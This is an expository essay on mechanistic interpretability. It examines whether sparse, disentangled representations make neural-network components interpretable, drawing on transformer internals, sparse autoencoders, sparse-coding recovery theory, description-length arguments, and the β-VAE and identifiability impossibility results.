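# Whether sparse, disentangled representations make the components of neural networks interpretable at scale

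## The claim, the units and the argument in outline

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. One of its central strategies is to find components small enough to understand singly, describe each one, and show how they combine to produce the behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was for years the main aim of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, but that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards safety work that should be useful sooner. The strategy depends on the components being interpretable, and two properties are supposed to make them so. Sparsity means that any one computation uses only a few of the network's components. Disentanglement means that each component stands for one thing, which can change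 without disturbing the rest. Researchers disagree about how far large networks have either property, and about whether having both would be enough to make the components interpretable.

Anyone who has a trained network can read every number in it exactly, billions of them in a large model, and can recompute every step from input to output. The network is still hard to understand because the numbers have no labels. Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that researchers know the arithmetic of each unit exactly but still cannot tell why all that arithmetic adds up to the behaviour they see.

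Researchers also cannot get around the list by recording what the network does with each possible input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can receive 10<sup>25</sup> different inputs that are only five pieces long. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the numbers in a network to a compiled computer program, a long string of instructions without the programmer's variable names. Reverse engineers can understand such programs, including some as large as an operating system, without trying every input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. Olah hopes that a network's numbers can serve the same purpose if somebody learns to read them.

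### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. A model given the words "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with a plural verb such as "have". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences of this kind, from a standard benchmark, to study how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. A model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cars", would get this sentence right, but it would get the sentence wrong if the subject were "secretary", which needs "has".

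The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here, for simplicity, one token per word), and looks up a vector for each. These vectors start the residual stream, a running vector at every token position that each layer reads from and adds to. Layer $i$ makes two additions:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block, and $m$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

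An attention block moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the position of "cars" and a key vector for that position and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. The head then adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at "cars". In this way, the information that "secretaries" is plural can reach the position where the model has to choose a verb.

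The MLP block works on each position separately. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give, it computes

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. The matrix $W_1$ has one row for each neuron. To get a neuron's activation, the model takes the dot product of that row with $h$, adds a constant, and applies the activation function $\sigma$, which in the simplest case (called ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_2$ has one column for each neuron, and the neuron adds its column, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. A neuron therefore has two sides: the pattern in the stream that switches it on, and the vector it contributes when it is on. Llama 3, the family of models that Arora and colleagues study, uses a more elaborate block in which one signal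 gates another, but its neurons have the same two sides. The block typically has many more neurons than the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of "have" minus the logit of "has" is a convenient measure of the behaviour, a single number that researchers can track while they change the model's internals.

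The entries of $W_1$ and $W_2$ are parameters, or weights. Training fixes them, and they are the same for every sentence. The entries of $r$, $a$, $m$ and $h$ and the values of the neurons are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. Olah compares parameters to a program's instructions and activations to the contents of its memory. A reader cannot interpret the instruction $y = x + 5$ without knowing what $x$ and $y$ are, or a weight of 0.3 between two units without understanding both units. This is why so much of the effort has gone into understanding activations first.

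### Why a neuron looked like a readable unit

A reverse engineer examining a block of memory has to decide where one variable stops and the next begins. A vector of several thousand activations poses the same problem, and in the residual stream the architecture doesn't determine the answer. If we rotated the whole stream and applied the opposite rotation in every matrix that reads from it, the network would behave identically (leaving aside some details of normalisation), but its individual coordinates would be completely different.

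Inside the MLP block this freedom disappears, because the activation function treats each coordinate separately. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). So the neuron axes matter to the computation in a way that other directions do not. Interpretability researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Olah compares it to a processor whose operations act on whole bytes. The hardware makes it convenient to keep one thing per byte, and activation functions should make it convenient for training to keep one thing per neuron, though they don't guarantee that it will.

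Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, built a research programme on that expectation. Studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, they described neurons for curves at particular angles and neurons for dogs' heads, and argued that the typical neuron is understandable. They also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no visible property. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can interpret it as any one of them.

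Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour in connection with both. Even then, whether the concepts count as unrelated depends on whether one examines the neuron's inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if classified by what activates it, but has a single function if classified by what it contributes.

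A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Much of the field therefore stopped interpreting individual neurons and began training sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and the hope is that each feature represents one concept. The choice of unit is now open again. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its founding examples, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, defend neurons as units that people can describe and whose activity they can predict. "Component" is a neutral word for anything someone proposes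 to explain separately, such as a neuron, a feature, a single weight or a group of weights.

### The argument in five premises

The case for sparse, disentangled components is rarely written out in full. It needs at least these premises:

1. Each computation the network performs uses only a few of its many parts.
2. Those parts correspond to separable concepts, one to a part.
3. A procedure that searches for sparse descriptions recovers those parts, as opposed to some other set that is equally sparse.
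4. The recovered parts are the ones the network itself computes with.
5. All of this continues to hold, at a cost people can bear, as models grow.

"Few" in premise 1 can mean that few units are active on a given input (activation sparsity) or that each unit connects to few others because most weights are exactly zero (weight sparsity). A network could have either without the other. In the running example, activation sparsity would mean that only a handful of components respond to "The secretaries near the cars", and weight sparsity would mean that each of those components has a short list of inputs to trace.

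Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. A code can switch on only three units out of a million for each sentence and still choose those three arbitrarily, in which case no single unit means anything. Premise 2 also implicitly requires that people can understand what each unit represents. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow that a network may have concepts for which people have no words, so a part could be perfectly separable and still unreadable.

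*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's account of the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, places dictionary methods within the wider literature on disentanglement but notes that this literature generally assumes there are no more factors than dimensions. Dictionary methods assume there are more, so results about disentanglement do not automatically carry over to them.

Premise 3 concerns the search procedure. The usual objective for a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and a sparse code, but contains no term for meaning. If several dictionaries do about equally well on both, the objective does not favor the one whose entries are concepts. Premise 4 can fail even when premise 3 holds for some set of concepts, because information can be present in the activations in an orderly and recoverable form without any later part of the network using it.

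Which premises are hardest to defend depends on the unit. Anyone who reads the network's own neurons can skip most of premise 3, since there is nothing to recover, and has a stronger case for premise 4, but must defend premise 2 against the cat-and-car neuron. A learned dictionary is meant to make premise 2 easier to defend, but it makes premises 3 and 4 harder. Arora and colleagues object that learned features only approximate the original model and leave an error term that nobody can interpret. A third approach trains a network from the start with most of its weights at zero. This makes part of premise 1 true by design but moves much of the doubt to premise 5, because the resulting network has to be worth having.

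### Four meanings of success

Claims that a method "works" are hard to compare because researchers test different things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four outcomes. Suppose a dictionary trained on the model in the running example contains a feature that someone has labelled "plural subject".

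Recoverability means that the procedure finds the true underlying structure. Researchers can test this directly on data they generated from a known list of directions. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so the evidence there is indirect.

A feature is semantically interpretable if its label predicts its activity or its effects on sentences that weren't used to choose the label. The most important test sentences are near misses. The feature should be active on "The secretaries near the car" and inactive on "The secretary near the cars"; if it is active on both, "contains a plural noun" is the better label.

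This feature is mechanistically faithful if the model uses it to choose between "have" and "has" when no one intervenes. To have behavioural utility, it only needs to help with a stated task, such as detecting agreement errors or making the model produce a plural verb on demand.

Lamsiyah and colleagues use a small calculation, adapted from a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues, to show that the last two can differ. The model's state has three coordinates, and its output is $g(h) = h_2 + h_3$, which can be read as the score in favour of "have". The plural sentence produces the state $h_A = (2, 0, 1)$ and the singular one $h_B = (0, 0, 0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0. Coordinate 1 differs between the sentences, but the output ignores it. Coordinate 2 could affect the output, but it is zero in both cases, so the difference in output comes entirely from coordinate 3.

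Now suppose that a researcher proposes the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ as the feature for plural subjects. It looks good. Its value is √2 on the plural sentence and 0 on the singular one. The researcher then tries the standard causal test, which is to copy the feature's value from the plural run into the singular run:

$$h'_B = h_B + v\,v^{\top}(h_A - h_B) = (1, 1, 0), \qquad g(h'_B) = 1$$

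The output switches to exactly the plural value, even though coordinate 3, which carries the difference in normal operation, has not changed. The edit took its signal from a coordinate that has no effect on the output and delivered it through one that is normally inactive. The edit is enough to produce a plural verb, but the model does not ordinarily choose its verbs by way of $v$. Setting the coordinates of $h_A$ to zero one at a time shows this, because only the third changes the output.

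Semantic interpretability is evidence for premise 2, recoverability for premise 3 and mechanistic faithfulness for premise 4. The fourth outcome, utility, corresponds to none of the premises. It may matter most to someone building a monitoring tool, and it is good evidence that a component contains usable information, but a useful component need not be one of the network's working parts.

### Three meanings of scale

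Premise 5 is also ambiguous, because "scale" can mean the size of the model, the number of components, or the breadth of behaviour the explanation covers.

Model size is the most familiar of these, usually given as a count of parameters. It determines how much compute and memory are needed to run the model and store its activations, even before any interpretation begins. The number of components is a separate quantity. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, but the researcher chooses the size of a dictionary, and can train a very large dictionary on a small model or the reverse. Each additional component takes more work to describe. Connections can take even more, since $n$ components have up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Sparse connections are attractive partly because most of those pairs would then be unconnected and need no description.

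Breadth is the sense of scale that is easiest to overlook. The agreement experiments of Arora and colleagues are large in the first two senses, because they use Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, and treat its individual neurons as candidate components. They are deliberately narrow in the third sense. They use four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the relevant components and 40 more for testing them, and the model predicts one verb each time. The aim is to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token. A model that writes a page of argument, or works on software for an hour, produces thousands of tokens, each depending on the ones before, and researchers still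 find it hard to identify and summarise the computations that run through such a sequence.

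## Why sparsity should reveal structure

Besides activation sparsity and weight sparsity, a network can have circuit sparsity, which means that a whole behaviour requires only a few components. The same network can have very different degrees of each, and the arguments for sparsity do not all rely on the same kind.

### What to count

Activation sparsity depends on the input. For a set of $m$ units with activations $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$, the L0, written $\|z\|_0$, is the number of nonzero activations. *Sparling* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) defines density as the average L0 over the data divided by $m$, and sparsity as one minus the density. In one of its tasks, a network reads noisy 100 × 100 pixel images of digits arranged in a circle. The intended code has ten units at each pixel, one for each digit. The average image contains 4.5 digits, so a correct code averages 4.5 active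 units out of 100,000, a density of 0.0045%.

Weight sparsity is the fraction of a network's parameters that are exactly zero. For a network with $P$ parameters $\theta$, it equals $1 - \|\theta\|_0/P$, and it does not depend on the input.

Circuit sparsity is defined only for a particular behaviour. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, requires a circuit to reproduce that behaviour under stated interventions. To measure circuit sparsity, a researcher must choose a metric (such as the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has"), a set of inputs, a rule for replacing everything outside the circuit (such as setting it to its average) and a tolerance. Circuit sparsity is then the largest fraction of components that the researcher can replace while the metric stays within the tolerance.

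Each of these properties can hold without the other two. For example, a network could have ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and one neuron for each of the 1,024 possible patterns. The neuron for pattern $s$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s \cdot x - 9)$, which is 1 if $x = s$ and 0 otherwise, because any other pattern makes the dot product at most 8. Exactly one neuron is active on every input, so activations are very sparse, but no weight is zero. If the output uses weights of +1 and −1 to indicate whether the number of +1s in the input is even, replacing any neuron gives the wrong answer on one pattern.

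As an example of weight sparsity alone, suppose a network has 1,000 such inputs and 1,000 neurons, where neuron $i$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + 2)$ and the output is the sum of all the neurons. In the first layer, 99.9% of the weights are zero, but every neuron is always active, and computing the sum exactly requires every neuron.

A network can have sparse circuits without sparse activations or weights. Suppose it has 1,000 neurons whose activations always lie strictly between 0 and 1, and none of its weights are zero. Two of the neurons feed the score for "have" with a weight of 1, and the other 998 with a weight of one millionth. Those 998 together contribute less than 0.001 to the score, so the first two are an adequate circuit for it.

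### Sparse coding of photographs

The hope that a search for sparse codes will turn up meaningful parts goes back to research on vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at one place, one angle and one scale. They modelled a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$ with coefficients $a_i$, and chose both to minimise

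$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity spread over many coefficients. All the forms of $S$ tested, including the absolute value, gave similar results.

Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images built from known parts, such as single pixels, gratings and small overlapping striped patches, and it recovered the parts each time. They then trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. Nearly all the patterns became localised edges or stripes at various angles and scales, much like those the cortical cells prefer. Principal components analysis, a standard method that looks for uncorrelated patterns at right angles to one another, had produced patterns spread across the whole patch.

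The artificial images are stronger evidence than the photographs that sparsity reveals structure, because the true parts are known only for the artificial images. For the photographs, the resemblance to brain cells is indirect support. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended the work to codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions, the case that matters for sparse autoencoders.

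### Fixing the axes

Why should a sparsity penalty find the real parts at all? Suppose somebody writes an activation vector $x$ as $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions in a dictionary and $z$ is the code. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$x = Dz = (DR)(R^{-1}z)$$

so the directions in $DR$, with the code $R^{-1}z$, reconstruct $x$ exactly as well. If nothing else constrains the code, there is no reason to label the columns of $D$ rather than those of $DR$.

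Requiring few nonzero entries removes most of this freedom. Zhao explains this with two coordinates. If the codes are dense, say (3, 1) and (1, 2), rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives other dense codes that are just as good. If the codes are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (5, 0), the same rotation raises the number of nonzero entries from three to six. More generally, suppose each entry is sometimes active alone. To keep those codes equally sparse, $R^{-1}$ has to map each of them to a vector with one nonzero entry, so each column of $R^{-1}$ can have only one nonzero entry. The only changes left are reordering and rescaling the directions, and neither alters which concepts they represent.

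Sparsity doesn't help separate features that are always active together. Zhao notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can do so reliably. If their activations also stay in the same proportion, sparsity favors merging the features, because one merged direction needs a single active entry where the two real ones need two.

When there are more directions than dimensions, many codes give the same $x$ even if $D$ is fixed. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) sets out when the sparsest of them is unique. The spark of $D$ is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If two different codes $z$ and $z'$ both reproduce $x$, then $D(z - z') = 0$, so $z - z'$ has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark, and so do $z$ and $z'$ combined. A code whose number of nonzero entries is less than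 half the spark is therefore sparser than every other code for $x$.

Finding the spark requires a search through subsets of columns, but there is a bound that is easy to compute. Scale every direction to length one and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. The spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so a code with $k$ active entries is the unique sparsest code if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

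Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, but the same condition ensures that two practical procedures find it. One greedily adds one direction at a time, and the other minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries instead of the number of nonzero entries.

The condition is very restrictive at the sizes that interest interpretability researchers. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. But a million directions form 500 billion pairs, and the largest overlap among them is about 0.11. At that overlap, the condition guarantees uniqueness for only about five active entries. Even the best arrangement of the directions could not bring the largest overlap much below $1/\sqrt{4096}$, which gives a limit of about 32. Dictionaries in use have tens or hundreds of active entries. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024)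 cites a dictionary for GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, with 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions and 65 active entries per token. For that many random directions, the guarantee would cover only two active entries.

However, codes with more active entries than the guarantee covers can be unique and recoverable. The spark of a random dictionary is one more than the number of dimensions, so in 4,096 dimensions a code with up to 2,048 active entries is the unique sparsest one, though a practical procedure may not find it. Bruckstein and colleagues tested both procedures with 200 random directions in 100 dimensions, where $\mu$ was 0.424. The guarantee covered only one active entry, but both procedures recovered codes with as many as 26 active entries.

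Average-case theory accounts for much of this gap. With $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, and $m$ much larger than $n$, minimising the absolute values recovers a typical code if $k$ is below roughly

$$\frac{n}{2\ln(m/n)}$$

and usually fails above it. This works out at about 370 active entries for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, and about 110 for the size of the GPT-2 dictionary. *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* also gives a stricter threshold for recovering every code of a given sparsity, lower by a factor of $e$. That 2012 paper's threshold would still allow about 140 entries in the larger example.

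Random dictionaries are not the problem, but in a learned dictionary, related concepts may well have similar directions. A single pair of directions that overlaps by 0.9 reduces the worst-case guarantee to one active entry. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives an average-case result that requires the codes to be random, but not the dictionary. Under this result, the probability of recovery is at least $1 - 2m\,e^{-1/(8\mu^2 k)}$. For a million directions with $\mu = 0.11$, this bound is negative even for one active entry, so it guarantees nothing. The codes for text are also unlikely to be random, because some features occur together. A plural subject, for instance, always comes with a plural noun.

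Reconstruction error weakens the case further. If a code satisfies the uniqueness condition and reproduces $x$ to within an error $\delta$, Bruckstein and colleagues show that the sparsest code within that error can differ from it by up to $2\delta/\sqrt{1 - \mu(2k-1)}$. With $\mu = 0.11$, this bound is about $3\delta$ for three active entries and $20\delta$ for five. The GPT-2 dictionary leaves 7% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about a quarter as large as the typical variation in the activations.

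All these results also assume that the dictionary is known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where researchers have to learn $D$ from the same activations they want to decode. Sparse coding alternates between estimating the codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes, and it can settle on a poor solution. Sparse autoencoders instead compute each code in one pass, with a matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of encoder cannot achieve optimal recovery, and suggest that such failings may help explain why learned features sometimes differ from one model to another.

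In some settings, sparsity provably identifies parts that nobody has listed in advance. For tasks like the circle of digits, Gupta and colleagues prove that a network trained only on the final answers must locate the right intermediate parts if its answers are accurate enough and its code is as sparse as the true one. In synthetic tests, they located the parts with more than 90% accuracy. But the theorem also assumes that each part depends on a small window of the input, that the parts lie far apart, and that a part's appearance is independent of its position. The parts must also contain everything needed for the answer, and changing the parts must sometimes change the answer. Some of their test tasks violate the spacing condition. A residual stream has no obvious equivalent of these windows, so it is hard to see how the theorem would apply there.

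### Shorter descriptions

Another argument for sparsity appeals to Occam's razor. Specifying which 50 of a million entries are active takes about 780 bits, and adding 8 bits for each magnitude brings the total to about 1,180. Sending 4,096 activations at 8 bits each takes about 32,800 bits. A code 28 times shorter than the raw numbers has presumably captured some regularity in them.

Ayonrinde and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing between dictionaries. They imagine sending activations to a friend, who needs the codes and also the dictionary for decoding them. The best dictionary is the one that makes the whole message shortest for a given accuracy. Leaving the dictionary aside, they bound the length of a code by

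$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits per magnitude. For the GPT-2 dictionary, with $B = 7$, this gives 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for the raw activations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same quantity to measure how concise an explanation is.

The comparison is biased towards the sparse code, as Ayonrinde and colleagues partly concede, because it loses 7% of the variance while the raw activations lose nothing. An ideal dense code allowed the same error would need at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07)$ bits per number, or about 1,470 bits for all 768. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from tolerating error. Better coding would also shorten the sparse message, to about 1,100 bits, which is a modest advantage over the dense code.

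The dictionary is the larger omission. A million directions in 4,096 dimensions contain about 4 billion numbers, or 33 billion bits at 8 bits each. The sender transmits the dictionary only once and saves about 31,600 bits on every activation, so the total savings match the dictionary's size after roughly a million tokens. That is a small amount of text for an account of everything a language model does, but it may be far too much for an account of one behaviour. The verb-agreement sentences that Arora and colleagues use, for example, come to well under a million tokens. A person who wants to understand the dictionary also still has a million entries to interpret.

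Counting bits has one clear advantage over counting active entries because it penalises extreme sparsity. A dictionary could contain a separate entry for every possible text. Each activation would need only one active entry, the lowest L0 possible, but the dictionary would be a lookup table with no reusable parts. For GPT-2 and texts of 128 tokens, identifying the entry takes about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiply by the 7 bits of precision instead of adding them, as their formula does.) The lookup table therefore has a longer code than the ordinary dictionary, even if we ignore its enormous number of entries.

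The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a dictionary splits features. Suppose "plural" and "subject" are each active on 10% of tokens and are independent, so both are active on 1%. A dictionary with those two features has an average L0 of 0.20. If it adds a third feature for "plural subject" and uses the other two only when they occur alone, the average falls to 0.19. This kind of split lowers L0 however rarely the two features occur together. But if each feature is encoded separately, the split increases the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token, so minimizing description length favors keeping only the two general features. If the two occurred together on 8% of tokens, the split would reduce the description length to 0.685 bits per token, and minimizing it would favor adding the third feature.

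Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the rule on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The features in the sparsest codes looked like whole digits from the training data, and those in the densest looked like small fragments. The dictionary that gave the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. This is encouraging, but it is a human judgement that strokes are the right parts, and handwritten digits are far simpler than the activations of a language model.

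### Lists a person can check

A short description can still be unreadable, as any compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. The explanation of several active features together should be approximately the sum of the explanations of each one:

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

One argument for sparsity is that human working memory is limited. A person who had to consider every pair among 4,096 active units would face more than 8 million pairs. With 50 active features there are only 1,225, and if the features are additive, nobody has to examine the pairs at all. A list of 50 features is long, but a person can check each one.

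Activation sparsity alone does not reduce the number of causes needed to explain a whole behaviour. In the network with 1,024 pattern neurons, only one is active on any input, but an explanation of how the network works has to include all of them. Tracing what activates a unit is also slow if every unit takes input from thousands of others, which is one reason to train networks with sparse weights.

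Additivity also has a drawback, because a list of features can leave out how they fit together. Klindt and colleagues describe the binding problem, in which "a blue triangle and a red square" gives the same sum of features as "a red triangle and a blue square". In the agreement task, a reader given only the features "secretary", "car", "singular" and "plural" could not tell which noun was plural, and the verb depends on that. The network needs a feature for the combination, such as "plural subject", or some other way to represent the relation.

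A more basic objection is that there is a gap between premises 1 and 2, because a short list can be as arbitrary as the output of a hash function. The requirement to reconstruct activations rules out most arbitrary codes. If there are far more activations than dictionary entries, a fixed set of directions cannot fit them all when entries are assigned arbitrarily, so entries have to be reused on inputs that have something in common. This constraint weakens as the dictionary grows, and it disappears if the dictionary is a lookup table with a separate entry for each activation. Even when entries are reused, a person may not recognise what the inputs have in common.

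Klindt and colleagues review some early tests of whether people recognise such structure in word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. People see a set of words that belong together according to one coordinate, plus an intruder, and try to pick the intruder. In one experiment, people averaged 57% on the original embeddings and 71% on sparse versions of them. In another, precision rose from 46% for a dense code to 92% for a sparse one, although the two codes predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. These sparse codes were therefore not like hashes, but the second experiment also required all entries to be non-negative, so its improvement may not be due to sparsity alone.

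## What disentanglement adds, and when it is impossible

A sparse code can still be entangled. An object that moves on a 10 × 10 grid and has one of ten colours has 1,000 possible states. A lookup table with one unit for each state is as sparse as a code can be, but it is entangled because every unit stands for a combination of column, row and colour. Moving the object one step switches one unit off and another on. An alternative code uses three numbers, for column, row and colour. This code is dense, since all three numbers are usually nonzero, but it is disentangled because each number depends on only one property of the object.

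### Definitions

A representation is usually called disentangled if each coordinate matches one factor of variation, meaning one of the separate properties that generated the data. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey et al., 2017) defines it as a representation in which each unit is sensitive to changes in one factor and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. Both definitions require a list of factors, which is easy to write for the grid but hard for text.

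Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations instead. In their version of the grid, an object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite one, and the colours run in a circle. Horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes then each form a group, meaning a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo, and each group leaves the other two properties alone. Write $G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c$ for all the transformations together and $f(w)$ for the representation of a world state $w$. The representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets two conditions:

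1. Transforming the world and transforming the representation give the same result, so that $f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$ for every $g$ in $G$.
2. The representation space splits into parts, $Z = Z_x \oplus Z_y \oplus Z_c$, and each group changes only its own part.

Each part can have several dimensions and need not line up with the coordinate axes, so a representation could satisfy this definition and still look unreadable to someone who inspects its coordinates one at a time.

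The definition also implies that some factors cannot be separated. If we turn a book 90 degrees about one axis and then about another, its final orientation depends on the order of the turns. Rotations in three dimensions therefore do not split into independent groups, one for each axis, although rotation as a whole can be separate from colour. The same group can also split in more than one way. A cycle of six colours is also the product of a cycle of two and a cycle of three, and some groups can even be decomposed in ways that mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues leave open how to find the natural decomposition, but suggest that an agent might discover it by acting on the world.

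The interventional sense of disentanglement concerns how the output changes when someone edits a coordinate of the representation. In the verb-agreement example, changing the coordinate for a plural subject to its singular value should turn "have" into "has", not "had". The usual definition concerns which coordinates change when a factor in the input changes. A coordinate can satisfy the usual definition but not the interventional one, because later layers may use it for several purposes.

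### The β-VAE

Research on disentanglement long concentrated on images, and its best-known method tried to obtain separate factors by rewarding statistical independence. The β-VAE is a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over a short vector $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from a sample of $z$. Training maximises

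$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. This second term limits how much information the encoder can pass on and pushes the coordinates towards independence. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$.

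Higgins and colleagues raised $\beta$, in one case to 250. On photographs of celebrities, single coordinates then controlled head angle, emotion or hair style, while an ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender. Higher values of $\beta$ tended to lose fine detail in the reconstructions. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) traces the disentangling to the limited capacity of $z$ and proposes relaxing this limit gradually during training to improve the reconstructions too.

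The 2017 paper already acknowledges two difficulties. Researchers can't calculate the best $\beta$ in advance, so they have to choose it using some labels or by looking at the images. Also, independent coordinates are not necessarily disentangled. For example, principal components analysis finds uncorrelated coordinates that generally don't match the factors.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that independence can never be enough by itself. Suppose a program draws rectangles whose width $z_1$ and height $z_2$, measured relative to their averages, are independent standard normal variables. Now define

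$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ each have variance 1, and their covariance is zero. Because they are jointly normal, they are also independent. A second program could draw $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, compute the width and height from them, and produce the same images with the same probabilities. The factors that vary are width and height in the first program, but size and elongation in the second. We cannot tell from any collection of images which program made them, and a representation that disentangles one program's factors entangles the other's.

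The proof extends this to two or more independent factors that have a probability density. It converts each factor to its percentile and each percentile to the corresponding value of a normal variable. It then multiplies these values by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, of which there are infinitely many, and reverses the first two steps. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones.

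This is a nonlinear version of the rotation that sparsity rules out for dictionaries. The theorem does not apply to sparse dictionaries because they rely on stronger assumptions. One is that features combine linearly, whereas the construction in the proof is generally nonlinear when the factors are not normally distributed. The other is that features are exactly zero most of the time, which means they lack the probability density the theorem requires. So a dictionary can recover the factors only if the network already represents them linearly.

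Klindt and colleagues cite theory that gives some reason to expect this. Under certain conditions, networks trained to classify their inputs represent the underlying factors up to a linear transformation, and sparse coding can then pick out the individual factors. The conditions include that training reaches the best possible solution and that every factor matters for the task, and a real language model is unlikely to meet them exactly.

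The theorem leaves open whether training on real data favours the right factors anyway. Locatello and colleagues tested this with the β-VAE and five related methods on seven image data sets with known factors. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each method and data set, and scored them on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

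There was no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Reconstruction error and similar scores did not consistently track disentanglement. Settings that worked best on one data set matched or beat a random choice on another only 59% of the time, or 55% if the measure of disentanglement also changed. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

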